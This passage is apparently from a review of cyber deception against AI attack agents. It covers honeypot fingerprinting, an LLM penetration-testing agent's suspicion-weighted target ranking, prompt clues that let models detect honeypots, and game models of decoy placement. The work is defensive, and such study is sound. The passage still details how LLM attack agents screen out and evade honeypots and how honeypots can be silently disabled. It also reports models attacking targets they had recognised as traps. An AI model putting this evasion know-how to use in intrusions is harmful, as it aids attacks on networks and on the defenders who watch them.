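| Inconsistent shell (command line) | Commands return prepared text, and changes don't last | The machine allows only a few commands |
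| Implausible identity | The services, hardware and files don't belong together | Someone set the machine up for testing |
| Blocked outbound traffic | The operator must stop intruders from attacking others through it | A firewall limits outgoing connections |

Bridges and colleagues describe honeypots that imitated one small internet-connected device but seemed to run several databases, and others that had too little memory or disk space for the machine they imitated. Many operators also keep the default settings. In a study that Bridges and colleagues cite, researchers wrote 20 signatures for the default replies of open-source honeypots and used them to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet.

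Some of these clues are easy to remove. Changing the banners, files and services of Cowrie, the scripted honeypot in the AgentSnare tests, makes it much harder to detect. Completing a protocol takes far more work. Reed found that imitating a single file-sharing service took three months. A language model can make a simulated shell more convincing, but Bridges and colleagues expect an intelligent attacker to find other signs. Blocked outbound traffic is the most awkward clue to remove because the block keeps intruders from using the honeypot against other people.

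A published clue stops working once developers fix the honeypot and operators install the new version, but many operators are slow to update. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites an internet-wide study that identified 7,605 honeypots of nine types, 27% of which had gone without an update for 31 months.

Fingerprinting also carries a risk for the attacker. Testing a honeypot with unusual messages requires contacting it, which may alert the defender even if the attacker then goes elsewhere.

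### A target score that includes suspicion

*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built to use such clues to choose targets. The attacker, a language-model agent running on OpenAI's o3-mini, starts with a list of hosts that an earlier scan marked as vulnerable. It tries to break into as many real hosts as possible with a fixed amount of money to spend on model use.

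1. Before entry, a conventional program compares each host's low-level replies with those of known honeypots and known real machines. It gives the host a score b between 0 and 1, with higher values for hosts that look more genuine. The attacker drops any host with b below 0.5.
2. The attacker ranks the remaining hosts and attacks the one with the highest positive score.
3. After a break-in, another program checks whether the shell behaves consistently and whether the host can send data out. If the host fails, the attacker abandons it.

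The ranking in step 2 uses the formula

s = bV − (1 − b)P − μc

V is the CVSS severity of the host's flaw, rescaled from 0 to 1, c is the amount already spent on the host, and μ is a weight that rises when the attacker spends faster than planned. P is the penalty for entering a honeypot. Xie and colleagues set it at 0.438, the average dollar cost of each honeypot that a simpler attacker entered.

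The formula is a rule of thumb. Its first two terms would be an expected gain, with a chance b of winning V and a chance 1 − b of losing P, if b were the probability that a host is real, but b only measures resemblance. The formula also subtracts dollars from a severity score, so a different choice of units would change the ranking.

### How little suspicion it takes to change the choice

Suppose an attacker must choose between a honeypot with a severe advertised flaw and a real host with a milder one. The attacker has spent nothing on either, so c = 0.

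| Host | V | b | bV | (1 − b)P | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.588 | 0.175 | 0.413 |
| Real host | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.525 | 0.131 | 0.394 |

The attacker picks the honeypot even though it looks less genuine. The score s changes by V + P, or 1.418, for each unit of b, so if the honeypot's b falls by 0.014, to 0.586, its score drops to 0.393 and the attacker picks the real host instead. One more clue, such as an odd error message, might lower b that much.

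A more severe flaw can offset only a little suspicion. Even at maximum severity, V = 1, the honeypot would lose once b fell below about 0.58. An implausibly severe set of flaws might also lower b.

The defender can instead make the real host look more like a honeypot. If giveaways copied from honeypots lower the real host's b from 0.70 to 0.60, its score falls to 0.275. The honeypot then keeps the higher score until its own b is close to 0.50, where the attacker would drop it anyway. This applies the two-sided disguise to the attacker's suspicion instead of its estimate of value.

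The suspicion score is therefore an input that both sides can try to influence. The attacker can add tests to make b more accurate, and the defender can compute changes that raise it for honeypots and lower it for real machines. The feature-altering program in Ouwehand's simulation did much the same against a honeypot detector.

The last term limits how long the honeypot keeps its lead. Xie and colleagues start μ at 10, so spending one cent on a host takes 0.1 off its score. In this example, spending a cent on the honeypot without success would put the real host ahead.

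### The test with 20 hosts

Xie and colleagues tested the attacker on eight open-source honeypots, including two configurations of Cowrie, and on 12 deliberately vulnerable practice machines that served as real hosts. Before entry, it identified four of the honeypots and rejected none of the real hosts. A simpler detector that used only banners identified three honeypots and wrongly rejected one real host, a difference of two machines. Rejecting none of 12 real hosts is also compatible with a true false-rejection rate of up to about 26%.

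The ranking results bear directly on misdirection. Among the 16 hosts that passed the screening, Xie and colleagues compared how many of the top five were real:

| Ranking | Real hosts in the top five, on average |
|---|---|
| Severity only | 3.00 |
| Random order | 3.75 |
| Genuineness score b only | 4.50 |
| Full score | 4.83 |

An attacker that ranked hosts by severity alone would have done worse than one that picked at random, because it would have put two honeypots in its top five. Nobody had designed these honeypots to attract this attacker. Adding b removed almost all of that attraction, although the comparison included only four honeypots.

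After entry, the main measure was how much the attacker spent on each honeypot. The average was 0.500 without a stopping rule and 0.438 with a simple one. The program that tests the shell and the outgoing connection reduced it to 0.042, about 92% less than with no rule. This program made no mistakes in 16 break-ins, eight on each kind of host.

That perfect record is largely due to the set-up, in which Xie and colleagues configured every real host to allow the outgoing test connection and every honeypot to block it. If a firewall also restricted outgoing connections from real servers, the same test could lead the attacker to abandon them. A defender could encourage this mistake by restricting outgoing connections from important servers, which is good practice anyway. A honeypot could also send data to a fake destination that the defender controls, but whether this would fool the attacker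 depends on how the attacker confirms that the data arrived.

The full comparison used budgets from $1 to $5, with three runs at each level. The table gives the averages at $5.

| Method | Real hosts confirmed | Honeypots entered | Spent on honeypots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2.33 | 58% | $0.20 |
| Equal budget for each host | 3.00 | 63% | $0.23 |
| Full method | 3.66 | 58% | $0.18 |

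The full method's average of 3.66 confirmed hosts per run is close to the maximum, because the agent could break into only four of the 12 real hosts. Over three runs, the full method confirmed 11 hosts, compared with 9 for equal budgets and 7 for random choice. With so few runs, the differences could easily be due to chance. At $1, all three methods averaged 0.33 confirmed hosts per run.

Avoiding honeypots can't explain much of the gain at $5, because the full method entered as large a share of them as random choice and saved only two cents. The random attacker's low spending also suggests that it, too, left honeypots soon after entering. Removing one part of the method at a time gives a better idea of what mattered:

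| Version, at $5 | Real hosts confirmed | Spent on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.66 | $0.18 |
| No screening or suspicion score before entry | 3.33 | $0.61 |
| No test after entry | 2.66 | $0.31 |
| No penalty for money already spent (μ = 0) | 0.33 | $0.00 |

Removing the last term of the score hurt performance the most. Without it, the attacker kept working on a host where it was making no progress and used up the budget before reaching any honeypot. Screening before entry mainly saved money, since removing it led to only one fewer confirmed host over three runs.

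A weakness of the penalty P is that it is set to 0.438, the simpler attacker's loss per honeypot, although the improved attacker loses only 0.042. An attacker that lowered P to match would be much less cautious about entering. In the two-host example, the honeypot would then keep its lead until its b had fallen by 0.058, about four times the previous margin.

Xie and colleagues assume passive defenders, so entering a honeypot has no consequences beyond the money spent. They define the share of honeypots entered as a fraction of those that passed the screening, and by that definition the full method enters more than two per run. (The percentages fit counts out of all eight honeypots better, but then the attacker would have entered more honeypots than its screening let through.) Against a defender who revokes access or reroutes traffic at first contact, P should include the loss of the whole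 attack, and the attacker would have to be far more selective.

### Recognising honeypots from clues in the prompt

Xie and colleagues use conventional programs to identify honeypots. Cordeiro and colleagues tested whether a language model can do it. Their system, Rouxii, sends a fixed set of probes and gives the results to a model, which labels each service as real, absent or a honeypot. They tested two versions of the prompt and kept everything else the same. One version contains only the raw results. The other also points out known signs of honeypots in those results and gives a rule for classifying them.

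The test used three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, on 11 network layouts with 12 repetitions of each. The honeypots were Cowrie, which imitates a remote-login service; Conpot, which imitates industrial controllers; and GasPot, which imitates the gauges on fuel tanks.

| | Without clues | With clues |
|---|---|---|
| All honeypot services identified | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |
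| Remote login (Cowrie) | 98 of 144 (68%) | 141 of 144 (98%) |
| Industrial (Conpot and GasPot) | 91 of 864 (11%) | 838 of 864 (97%) |
| Real login service mistaken for a honeypot | 7 of 142 (5%) | 1 of 142 (0.7%) |

The raw results contained at least one known sign of a honeypot in nearly every case, with or without clues in the prompt, but the models often failed to interpret it. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that framing, not evidence, limits detection. "Knowledge" may be a better word than "framing", since the prompt explained how to interpret the signs.

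The result is bad for defenders who use these honeypots unmodified, because the explanation fits in a prompt and an attacker needs no special training to use it. Even without clues, one model, Gemma 4, recognised Cowrie in all 48 of its trials, probably because its training data included a lot about ordinary login services. A default copy of Cowrie may be a poor lure for such a model, even with an attractive banner.

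The 97% figure is weaker evidence about other honeypots, because Cordeiro and colleagues wrote the clues for the same three programs they then used in the test. A custom honeypot, or a real system used as one, might show none of those clues.

The test also had no real industrial devices, so a model that called every industrial service a honeypot would have scored 100% on that row with no false alarms. The 0.7% false-alarm rate comes from repeated trials with one real login service, so it is weak evidence of how often the attacker would reject real machines on a varied network.

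An attacker who recognizes a honeypot may tamper with it rather than avoid it. Cordeiro and colleagues found flaws that let an attacker disable one of the honeypots without leaving an entry in its log, and falsify the data that another one reports. They reported the flaws to the developers, and Cowrie's developers have since fixed a separate flaw that made sessions hang. A defender should therefore update a honeypot like any other software and keep a record of its traffic elsewhere.

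### Recognising a trap and attacking it anyway

Other evidence suggests that recognising a trap often makes little difference to what a model does. It comes from a questionnaire designed for people, from *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024). Each question shows text that an attacker might see, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. Participants mark the lines they would attack, in order of preference, and the lines they think are traps. Of the 174 questions, 71 contained a trap, 23 had a real weakness but no trap, and 80 had neither. The original study had 47 participants.

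Horizon3, a security company, gave the same questions to 21 models from ten providers. The researchers, Prinos, Brush and Denton, collected three answers to each question from each model, 10,962 in total.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a trap for attack | 78.5% | 37% |
| Identified a real weakness | 77.6% | 44% |

When a model mentioned a suspected trap in its reasoning, it still marked a trap for attack 73.4% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 98% of traps and attacked 73%, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised 10% and attacked 68%. Across the 21 models, the correlation between recognising traps and attacking them was close to zero (0.08, p = 0.73).

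A model can reasonably mark a suspected trap, because the questionnaire has no penalty for attacking a trap and no limit on the number of marks. In Xie and colleagues' score, P and c are therefore both zero, so s = bV, which is positive for any target that might be real. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar reasoning about a very old server version, which it described as a possible honeypot but "worth probing". The same model might choose differently if a wrong choice ended the attack.

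The models may also have marked more lines than people did, which could explain why they scored higher both for hitting traps and for finding real weaknesses. In a ten-line question with one trap, someone who marks four lines at random will hit the trap 40% of the time, and someone who marks eight will hit it 80% of the time. Their rate for finding real weaknesses would rise in the same way. Kahlhofer and colleagues warn that marking every line always counts as a match, though people did so in only 0.19% of their answers. Horizon3's white paper does not report how often the models marked every line or how often they marked harmless ones.

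Some apparent contradictions may involve two different lines. In one of Horizon3's examples, Kimi K2.5 labelled lines 11 and 12 as honeypot-style canaries, then marked a trap on line 10 for attack. It had identified some of the bait and missed the rest. ARTEX sometimes did the same with planted secrets.

The experiment also left out most of what an attack agent does. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model answered a single fixed prompt, with no tools or memory. An agent on a network sees the results of its choices. For example, it can try a password from a suspicious file, find that it fails, and treat similar files with more care.

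Rouxii offers a partial check because its models were given real scan results. After classifying the services, each model recommended a next step, first without a warning about honeypots and then with one. Even with the warning, the version with clues recommended attacking 21% of the services it had itself labelled as honeypots, and the version without clues recommended attacking 27%. Both rates are far below Horizon3's 73%. The recommendations can't simply be counted as mistakes, because Rouxii presented attacking a known honeypot as a legitimate option, which a model could choose in order to sabotage the honeypot.

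An attacker can avoid a trap without recognising it. In *Optional Traps*, the small model that requested no decoys skipped them because it had found a real key first. Researchers who count only visits to decoys can therefore mistake a lack of interest for suspicion.

### What a warning does to the attacker

Suspecting a honeypot can hinder attackers even if they never correctly identify one. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the Tularosa study, in which 130 professional penetration testers attacked networks with and without decoys. Those who knew there might be deception made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't reliably tell which machines were decoys.

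Tracebit similarly reports that, in its 951 AI attack runs on cloud accounts, telling a model that deception might be present could sharply reduce the rate of full compromise. According to hrbrmstr, Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models with a big drop. This is hard to reconcile with the questionnaire, in which the same model often attacked targets it suspected were honeypots. The difference might come from the environment, the prompt's wording or the kind of decoy, but no experiment has yet separated their effects.

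One likely reason is that a warned attacker also avoids real targets. In the Rouxii test, the warning led models to drop 40.1% of their planned targets when they had clues and 23.0% when they did not. These targets included real services and honeypots, which the published figures do not separate.

Tracebit deliberately exploited this kind of caution with a fake penetration-test report that described real targets as canaries. Without the report, four of the models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs. With the report as the only added trap, they did so in 2 of 40, by Tracebit's count. The report changed only what the agents believed about the real targets, so this is the clearest evidence that a defender can influence what an attacker suspects. The effect depends heavily on the model, though, since the report helped Astra.

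Tracebit concludes that more capable models are harder to deceive, while Horizon3 finds that capability provides no resistance. With all nine of Tracebit's traps in place, the same four models never reached an objective in 40 runs, but Astra did so in 8 of 10 runs, Opus in 3 and GLM in 2. Both conclusions can be right, because Tracebit measured whether traps kept the attacker from its goal, while Horizon3 measured whether the attacker would touch a trap at all. A strong model might touch many traps and still find the real target.

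### Is deception now useful only for detection?

Horizon3 argues from the questionnaire results that deception now serves to detect attackers rather than divert them. In the original study, a trap made people about 22% less likely to find a real weakness, presumably because it used up some of their attention. For the models, the corresponding change was a 9.9% increase, which was not statistically significant. Horizon3 attributes this to an automated attacker's ability to attack the trap and the real target at the same time.

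The evidence that honeytokens detect attackers is reasonably strong. If a model marks most traps, even ones it suspects, a honeytoken has a good chance of triggering an alert. In a more realistic setting, Tracebit's canaries also warned the defender before most successful attacks.

The evidence against misdirection is weaker, because a questionnaire that lets a model mark any number of targets gives it no reason to choose between two. Real attackers often have to choose. Xie and colleagues' agent could spend at most $5, and the agents in the AgentSnare experiment were limited to 200 commands. Horizon3's conclusion is more likely to hold for an attacker that can try everything at once.

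The order in which an attacker tries targets also matters, because a defender who ends the attack at first contact with a honeypot only needs the attacker to try the honeypot first. The questionnaire records the order of the marks, and Horizon3 lists a test of which line the models marked first, but its white paper does not give the result. That result would measure misdirection better than the total number of traps marked.

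Snehal Antani, Horizon3's chief executive, says in Chee's *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (2026) that well-placed deception, with a process for containing the attack, can make AI attackers "completely obsolete". Antani concedes that a capable attacker may still recognise the deception, and also recommends patching and access limits.

The gap between recognizing honeypots and avoiding them may not last, because an attacker's developer can close it with a few lines of code. Xie and colleagues' program drops every host with b below 0.5, so the agent never attacks it. A rule like this would make models with high recognition rates, such as Claude Opus 4.8, avoid the honeypots they recognize, but the attacker would also miss any real machine that looks suspicious.

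This complicates Horizon3's advice to make bait obvious and plant it everywhere. The advice suits agents left to their own judgement, which took obvious passwords and keys between 83% and 100% of the time. Against an attacker that screens its targets, obvious bait lowers b and removes the decoy from the ranking. A defender who doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect could plant obvious honeytokens as alarms that take little effort to set up, and build a few more convincing honeypots near the machines that matter most.

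## How much delay misdirection buys when the attacker keeps searching or adapts

A honeypot can use up an attacker's time and money even if nobody acts on its alerts. The delay depends on how many decoys the attacker visits before reaching a real machine and how long each visit takes.

### An attacker that tries every host

Suppose an attacker works through a network's D decoys and R real hosts in random order until it breaks into a real one. The real hosts split that order into R + 1 stretches, counting the ones before the first real host and after the last. Each decoy is equally likely to fall into any stretch, so the attacker tries an average of D/(R + 1) decoys before the first real host. With nine decoys and one real host, the average is 4.5 decoys.

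Perfect steering would put every decoy at the top of the list, and the attacker would visit all D of them first. The delay is therefore at most the time spent on one decoy multiplied by D, however well the defender crafts the features.

How much delay steering adds depends on what the attacker wants. The table gives the average number of decoys visited on a network with eight decoys and 12 real hosts, the mix that Xie and colleagues used.

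| Attacker's goal | Random order | Perfect steering |
|---|---|---|
| Any real host | 0.6 | 8 |
| One particular real host | 4 | 8 |
| Every real host | 7.4 | 8 |

Steering matters most against an attacker that will accept any foothold. If the attacker wants one specific machine, such as the payroll server, steering at most doubles the number of decoys it visits. An attacker that intends to break into every machine will visit nearly all the decoys anyway.

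Xie and colleagues' attacker lost an average of $0.50 per honeypot when it had no rule for leaving, and $0.042 when it tested for honeypots after entry. Eight decoys would therefore cost it at most $4.00 without a rule and $0.34 with the test, which are 80% and about 7% of the largest budget in those tests, $5. An attacker that looks for any real host, picks at random and has no rule for leaving would lose about $0.31, almost as much as a perfectly steered attacker that tests for honeypots. The defender may therefore gain more from a honeypot that holds the attacker longer than from one that attracts it more reliably.

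These sums are amounts of money. The delay can be much shorter than they imply, because an attacker can run several agents at once. Ten agents could attack nine decoys and one real host simultaneously, and the attacker would compromise the real host as quickly as if the decoys weren't there.

Simulations can make it hard to tell delay from detection. Reti, Elzer and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation*, ran scripted attackers on a simulated network with three sensitive hosts. If an attacker broke into a honeypot, it lost and the run ended. Two honeypots cut one attacker's success rate from 100% to below 40%, and ten cut it to below 10%. Because of the rule that ended runs, honeypots on their own made the runs shorter.

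Calculating the odds for an attacker that visits hosts in random order gives similar results. With two honeypots, an attacker that needs any one of the three sensitive hosts reaches one before any honeypot 60% of the time, and an attacker that needs all three succeeds 10% of the time. Reti and colleagues tested both goals, and the two figures average 35%. The simulated honeypots therefore seem to have worked by ending attacks at first contact, not by steering attackers.

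### When an attractive look becomes evidence

Steering depends on the attacker taking a honeypot's features at face value. An attacker that knows defenders plant tempting features can treat them as a warning.

Suppose 10% of hosts are honeypots, and a feature that attracts attackers, such as a well-known flaw, appears on 90% of honeypots and 5% of real hosts. Among 1,000 hosts, 90 honeypots and 45 real hosts have the feature, so a host with it is a honeypot with probability 90/135, or 67%. If only 20% of honeypots have it, that probability falls to 20/65, or 31%, but the other 80 honeypots have nothing special to attract an attacker.

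The best share of honeypots to give a tempting sign depends on how much the attacker knows. Suppose a real host with the sign is worth 2 to the attacker, a real host without it is worth 1, and a honeypot is worth nothing. A trusting attacker always picks a host with the sign. An informed attacker knows what percentage of hosts with and without the sign are honeypots, and picks from the group with the higher expected value.

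| Honeypots with the sign | Expected value, hosts with the sign | Expected value, hosts without it | Trusting attacker picks a honeypot | Informed attacker picks a honeypot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.67 | 0.99 | 67% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 53% | 53% |
| 20% | 1.38 | 0.91 | 31% | 31% |

Putting the sign on nearly every honeypot works best against the trusting attacker but fails almost completely against the informed one. A defender who might face either would do better to put it on about half of the honeypots. The informed attacker is then almost indifferent between machines with the sign and machines without it, so a slightly lower share would be safer.

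Adding honeypots also makes a host that shows the sign more likely to be a honeypot. If 40% of hosts were honeypots, as in Xie and colleagues' tests, and the sign appeared on 90% of honeypots and 5% of real hosts, 92% of the hosts showing it would be honeypots. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a related situation as a signalling game, in which one player sends a signal and the other decides what it means. The only signal in the model is whether a machine appears to be live. The share of honeypots determines which of three kinds of equilibrium applies.

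### Game models with an informed attacker

Many models of informed attackers are Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. According to *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017), cybersecurity models often make the defender the leader. The defender finds the attacker's best response to each possible disguise, then chooses the disguise for which that response does the least harm. *Coordinated Multi-Domain Deception* (2026) applies the same structure to systems that combine computers with physical equipment.

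*Deceiving Cyber Adversaries* (Schlenker, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three machines, worth 10, 0 and 6 to an attacker. The defender controls how each machine looks, but the machine worth 10 can only look like a Linux web server and the machine worth 6 can only look like a Windows web server. The worthless machine, which could be a honeypot, can look like either.

The attacker cannot distinguish machines with the same look, so it chooses a look and then picks a machine with that look at random. An informed attacker knows the machines' values and how the defender assigns looks, so it can work out the average value of the machines with each look. A naive attacker has a fixed preference, in this case for Windows.

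| Look of the worthless machine | Average value, Linux look | Average value, Windows look | Informed attacker gains | Naive attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Windows | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

The Windows disguise is better against the naive attacker because it puts the worthless machine where that attacker will look. It is useless against the informed attacker because it leaves the machine worth 10 as the only one that looks like Linux. The Linux disguise limits the loss to 6 against either attacker.

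Schlenker and colleagues prove that an informed attacker's expected gain is never below the average value of all the machines, which here is 16/3, or about 5.3. At least one group of machines that look alike must have an average value at or above the overall average, and the informed attacker can find that group. The defender does best by making every machine look the same, if possible, so that the attacker has to choose at random.

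This limit also applies to delay. An attacker that distrusts its scan results can shuffle its list of hosts and visit D/(R + 1) decoys on average, whatever the defender puts in the banners. Steering adds delay only against attackers that rely on features the defender controls.

Honeypots remain useful against an informed attacker because each one lowers the average value of the machines. Adding five more worthless machines would reduce that average from 5.3 to 2, provided that all eight machines looked the same. Against this attacker, the number of convincing honeypots matters, and making them especially attractive adds nothing.

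Finding the best disguise in this game is NP-hard. Schlenker and colleagues describe a fast method that chooses how each machine appears, one at a time, keeping the value of the attacker's best option as low as possible at each step. It repeats this with the machines in 1,000 random orders and keeps the best plan. On simulated networks with 15 machines, it finished in less than a second, and the attacker gained at most 3.4% more than under the exact solution.

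In further simulations, plans designed for a naive attacker did much worse against an informed one, except on networks of five machines. Plans designed for an informed attacker were safer but gave up much of the defender's advantage against a naive one. Real attackers may fit neither type. An informed attacker would need an insider or a leak to learn the whole plan, and Schlenker and colleagues expect most attackers to know more than the naive type but less than the informed one. *General-Sum Cyber Deception Games under Partial Attacker Valuation Information* (Thakoor, Tambe and colleagues, 2019) extends the work to defenders who know only partly how the attacker values each machine. Zhu and colleagues describe another approach, called a hypergame, in which each player acts on its own view of the game, which may be mistaken.

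The 2018 model also allows the attacker only one attack. It includes an informed attacker that chooses well, but not one that learns from a bad choice and tries again.

### Honeypots that look too good to be true

In Schlenker and colleagues' model, the defender chooses one fixed plan, but *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks* (Píbil, Lisý and colleagues, 2012) lets the defender randomise. In its opening example, two real servers are worth 4 and 3, and the defender makes a honeypot appear to be worth 5. A naive attacker chooses the honeypot, but a more sophisticated one may find it "too good to be true" and attack the server worth 4.

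The smallest version of their game is simple enough to solve by hand. It has one real server, equally likely to be worth 1 or 2, and one honeypot that can appear to be worth 1 or 2. The attacker sees both apparent values and attacks one machine. The table shows the attacker's average gain.

| Defender's plan | Attacker that picks the highest value | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No honeypot | 1.5 | 1.5 |
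| Honeypot always looks worth 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Honeypot copies the real server | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the honeypot always looks worth 2, an informed attacker that sees one server that looks worth 1 and another that looks worth 2 knows that the first is real. If the honeypot copies the real server, the attacker has to guess every time, and no other plan for the honeypot does better against an informed attacker.

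Píbil and colleagues also calculated the best plans for disguising up to five honeypots in networks with five real servers, each worth between 1 and 4. The attacker knows how many honeypots there are. When every honeypot looked worth 4, adding more after the first gave almost no further benefit. The best plans randomized the honeypots' apparent values, rarely using the lowest, and kept reducing the attacker's gain as the number of honeypots grew. Against these plans, an attacker that picked the highest apparent value did as well as one that played optimally.

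Píbil and colleagues then let the attacker run three imperfect tests before attacking. Each test recognised a real server 90% of the time and a honeypot 70% of the time. With the tests available, the defender's best plans more often gave honeypots an apparent value of 4. The researchers suggest that this is because the most valuable servers need more protection once a test can identify them as real.

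All of these results are calculations about idealised players. Neither study tested its disguises on an automated scanner.

### Attackers that train against deception

An attacker's developer can prepare a policy for false observations before the attack. One method is adversarial training, which alters observations during training so that the policy learns to act well despite the changes. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work. Early versions used weak alterations and brought only limited improvement in several Atari games. Later versions train the policy against a second learning program that crafts the observations, which makes the policy more robust but often takes more data and computing power. Other methods penalise a policy during training if a slight change in its observations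 alters its output.

Luu and colleagues propose filtering each observation before the policy receives it. Their system replaces each number with the nearest value from a short list learned from the training data. For example, a scanner might round every reply time to 1, 5 or 20 milliseconds. If a defender slows a reply from 1.5 to 2.5 milliseconds, both values become 1 and the policy receives the same input. Slowing it from 2.5 to 3.5 still changes the input, because 3.5 is closer to 5.

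A shorter list blocks more changes but discards more detail. Luu and colleagues showed this by training a model to predict the movements of a simulated walking robot. Shorter lists reduced the model's errors when someone tampered with the observations, and slightly increased them otherwise.

This research comes from games and robotics. In Luu and colleagues' setting, whoever crafts the input can change each number only slightly, but a network defender can replace an entire banner. Rounding does not undo a change from "patched" to "vulnerable", though it might reduce the effect of a small, calculated delay in reply times.

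Adversarial training might remove a policy's accidental preference for some odd combination of open ports, but it cannot help the policy distinguish a honeypot from a real server if their records are identical. In that case, the policy can learn only how often such a record belongs to a honeypot, which is the base-rate calculation again.

Training among decoys can even make a policy worse. For example, a policy that has learned to avoid old software would miss real servers that run it.

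### Learning from the first honeypot

An attacker can also adapt during the attack. In the earlier network, where 10% of hosts are honeypots, suppose the attacker thinks the tempting sign is equally likely to be on 90% or 20% of the honeypots. It attacks a host with the sign because the expected value is 1.03, slightly higher than the 0.95 for a host without it.

The host turns out to be a honeypot. The probability of this is 67% if the defender uses the sign heavily and 31% if lightly, so the attacker now puts the chance of heavy use at 68%. The expected value of another host with the sign falls to 0.89, below the 0.97 for a host without it. One honeypot is therefore enough to make this attacker avoid hosts with the sign, and the remaining tempting honeypots cause no further delay.

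A fixed policy would not make this correction. A language-model agent could make a rough version of it without retraining, but the experiments on such agents have not measured how quickly they do.

### Defenders who move or change their decoys

A defender can try to make the attacker's knowledge outdated by changing machines' addresses. *FRVM* (2018) analyses the extreme case where every address changes after each probe. An attacker that probes all N addresses once is certain to find a given host if the addresses stay fixed. When they change after every probe, each probe has a 1/N chance of success, so the attacker finds the host within N probes with probability 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 63% for a large network. The average number of probes needed to find the host only doubles, from about N/2 to N.

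Changing network addresses hinders attackers more when they rely on old scan results. Reti and colleagues compared three scripted attackers. The first scanned the whole network before attacking, the second scanned a single host and attacked it immediately, and the third tried exploits on every host without scanning for services. When addresses changed every 25 time steps, the first attacker never won because its scan results were out of date before it used them. Across tests that combined honeypots with changing addresses, the first attacker won 26% of the time, the second 44%, and the third 30%. An attacker can therefore adapt to changing addresses by attacking sooner after each scan.

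Changing addresses can also make an attacker visit the same decoy again. If the attacker cannot tell which hosts it has already tried, choosing at random takes it to an average of D/R decoys before the first real host, instead of D/(R + 1). With nine decoys and one real host, the average rises from 4.5 to 9. The number of decoy visits is also no longer limited to D. An attacker that chooses a decoy on 90% of attempts would make an average of nine decoy visits before reaching a real host, even if the network had only one decoy. Changing addresses has this effect only if the attacker cannot recognise the machine in some other way, such as by its encryption key.

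A more flexible defender chooses when and where to deploy decoys during an attack. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) trained such a defender with reinforcement learning on an emulated network of eight hosts with real software and simulated users. Every five seconds, the defender can start a Cowrie honeypot on a host, plant a fake program that seems to offer administrator rights, isolate or reboot a host, collect more detailed logs, or wait.

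Trials on the network are slow, so the defender learns a model that predicts what will happen next and practises mostly on its predictions. One part of the model represents the effects of the defender's own actions, another represents ordinary user activity, and a third infers the attacker's behaviour from recent alerts and other observations.

Du and Kiekintveld used two scripted attackers that test for honeypots. The "Avoidant" attacker leaves a host at the first suspicious result, while the "Enticed" attacker may continue if the target seems valuable enough. A honeypot can therefore protect the host it runs on by scaring off the Avoidant attacker, but may not stop the Enticed one. The table shows the average loss per attack after three days of training (lower is better for the defender). Rainbow and IQN are standard reinforcement-learning methods.

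| Defender | Avoidant attacker | Enticed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| Rainbow | 102 | 76 |
| IQN | 118 | 84 |
| Fixed expert rules | 138 | 88 |
| Random actions | 152 | 242 |
| No action | 178 | 285 |

FOE-Dreamer's losses were roughly half those of the other learned defenders. A simpler version, with a predictive model but no separate parts for users and the attacker, had losses of 78 and 58, so a little under half of the improvement over Rainbow came from the predictive model alone.

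The comparison has two weaknesses. During training, FOE-Dreamer also learned from a record of the attacker's actions, which Rainbow and IQN did not use and a defender would not have for a real intruder. The main tests don't show how much of the benefit came from decoys and how much from isolating and rebooting hosts, because they include no version of the defender without decoys and the loss combines the attacker's progress with disruption to users.

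FOE-Dreamer trained against the same two attackers it later faced. Du and Kiekintveld did not test it against an attacker that learns, which might exploit patterns in its behavior. Against the Enticed attacker, FOE-Dreamer sometimes used both its decoys in the first 30 steps of a 100-step attack and had none left when the attacker moved to a second host.
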